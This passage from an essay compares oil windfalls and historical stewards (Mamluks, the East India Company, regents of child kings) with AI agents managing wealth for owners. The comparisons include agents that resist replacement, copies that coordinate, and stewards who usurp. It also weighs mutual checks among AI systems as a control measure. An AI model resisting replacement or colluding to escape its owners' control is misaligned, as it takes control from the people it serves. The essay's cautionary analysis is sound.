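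Studies disagree about whether oil income makes countries less democratic. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross studied 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo replied in 2011 with data going back to 1800, which they used to follow each country over time. They found no general tendency for governments to become more authoritarian as they earned more from oil and minerals. Ross and Jørgen Andersen answered that oil harms democracy only from about 1980, after many governments had taken over the oil companies and begun to collect the profits directly. If they are right, the effect of oil depends heavily on who receives the income, which is also the central question about AI.

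Comparisons within a single country avoid some of these difficulties. Francesco Caselli and Guy Michaels studied Brazilian towns that received large payments because of oil found off the nearby coast. The local governments reported spending much more on housing, schools and other services, but residents saw little improvement, and some of the money seems to have gone missing. Producing the oil employed few local people, so the towns resembled a place whose government suddenly gets money without needing its residents.

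Rulers with oil don't always neglect their citizens, though. Qatar gives its citizens free health care and schooling, as well as well-paid government jobs, and doesn't tax their incomes. They live comfortably but have little say in how the country is run. Migrant workers, who make up most of the population, get far less. Rulers may also share wealth because they fear a revolt. When uprisings spread through the Arab world in 2011, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion in extra spending on housing, jobs and benefits. If machines could put down a revolt, a ruler would have less reason to spend that money.

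Norway is usually cited as the exception. It had been a democracy for decades when companies found large amounts of oil there in 1969, so voters decided what to do with the money. Taxes still pay for most of the Norwegian budget, so the government has always needed people who work. Norway shows that a strong democracy can handle a windfall, but not whether one can survive when hardly anybody's work is worth taxing.

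### Where the comparisons fail

The mayors of the palace wanted the throne for their sons, the Mamluks feared for their lives, and the Company's clerks hoped to go home rich. An AI agent need not have such motives. Its designers can try to build one that doesn't mind being replaced, while no sultan could find soldiers who were indifferent to their own deaths. This is the strongest reason to hope that AI agents will be safer than human ones, but it depends on designers getting what they intended. Al-Salih chose boys without families and trained them for years, and the army they formed still killed his son.

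Human agents also had limits that AI agents may lack. They grew old and died, which gave the owner a chance to start again. They quarrelled over who should lead and had to persuade one another before they could act together. Copies of one AI system wouldn't die, and they might coordinate much more easily.

AI agents differ from the historical stewards most in ability. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, points out that theories of government assume rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds. That assumption holds in the historical cases. Turanshah understood that his father's commanders were dangerous but lacked the force to resist them, and the Company's directors could follow the accounts but received them late. An owner with a far more capable agent might have plenty of information and still not understand it.

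Child rulers come closest to this situation. Edward V of England became king at 12 in 1483, and within three months his uncle, who was supposed to protect him, had taken the throne as Richard III. But when Henry VI inherited the throne as a baby in 1422, his guardians ruled for him and handed over power when he was about 16. Comparing how often child and adult rulers lose their thrones to their advisers would be a better test than a few famous cases, but nobody seems to have done it.

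Henry, at least, didn't have to judge his guardians himself. His most powerful uncle in England wanted to govern as regent, but the other lords made him share power with a council. A household could try to copy this by dividing its fund among several AI systems and having each check the others. But the lords had their own reasons to stop any one of them from becoming too strong, and the household would have to find AI systems with similar reasons or build those reasons into them.
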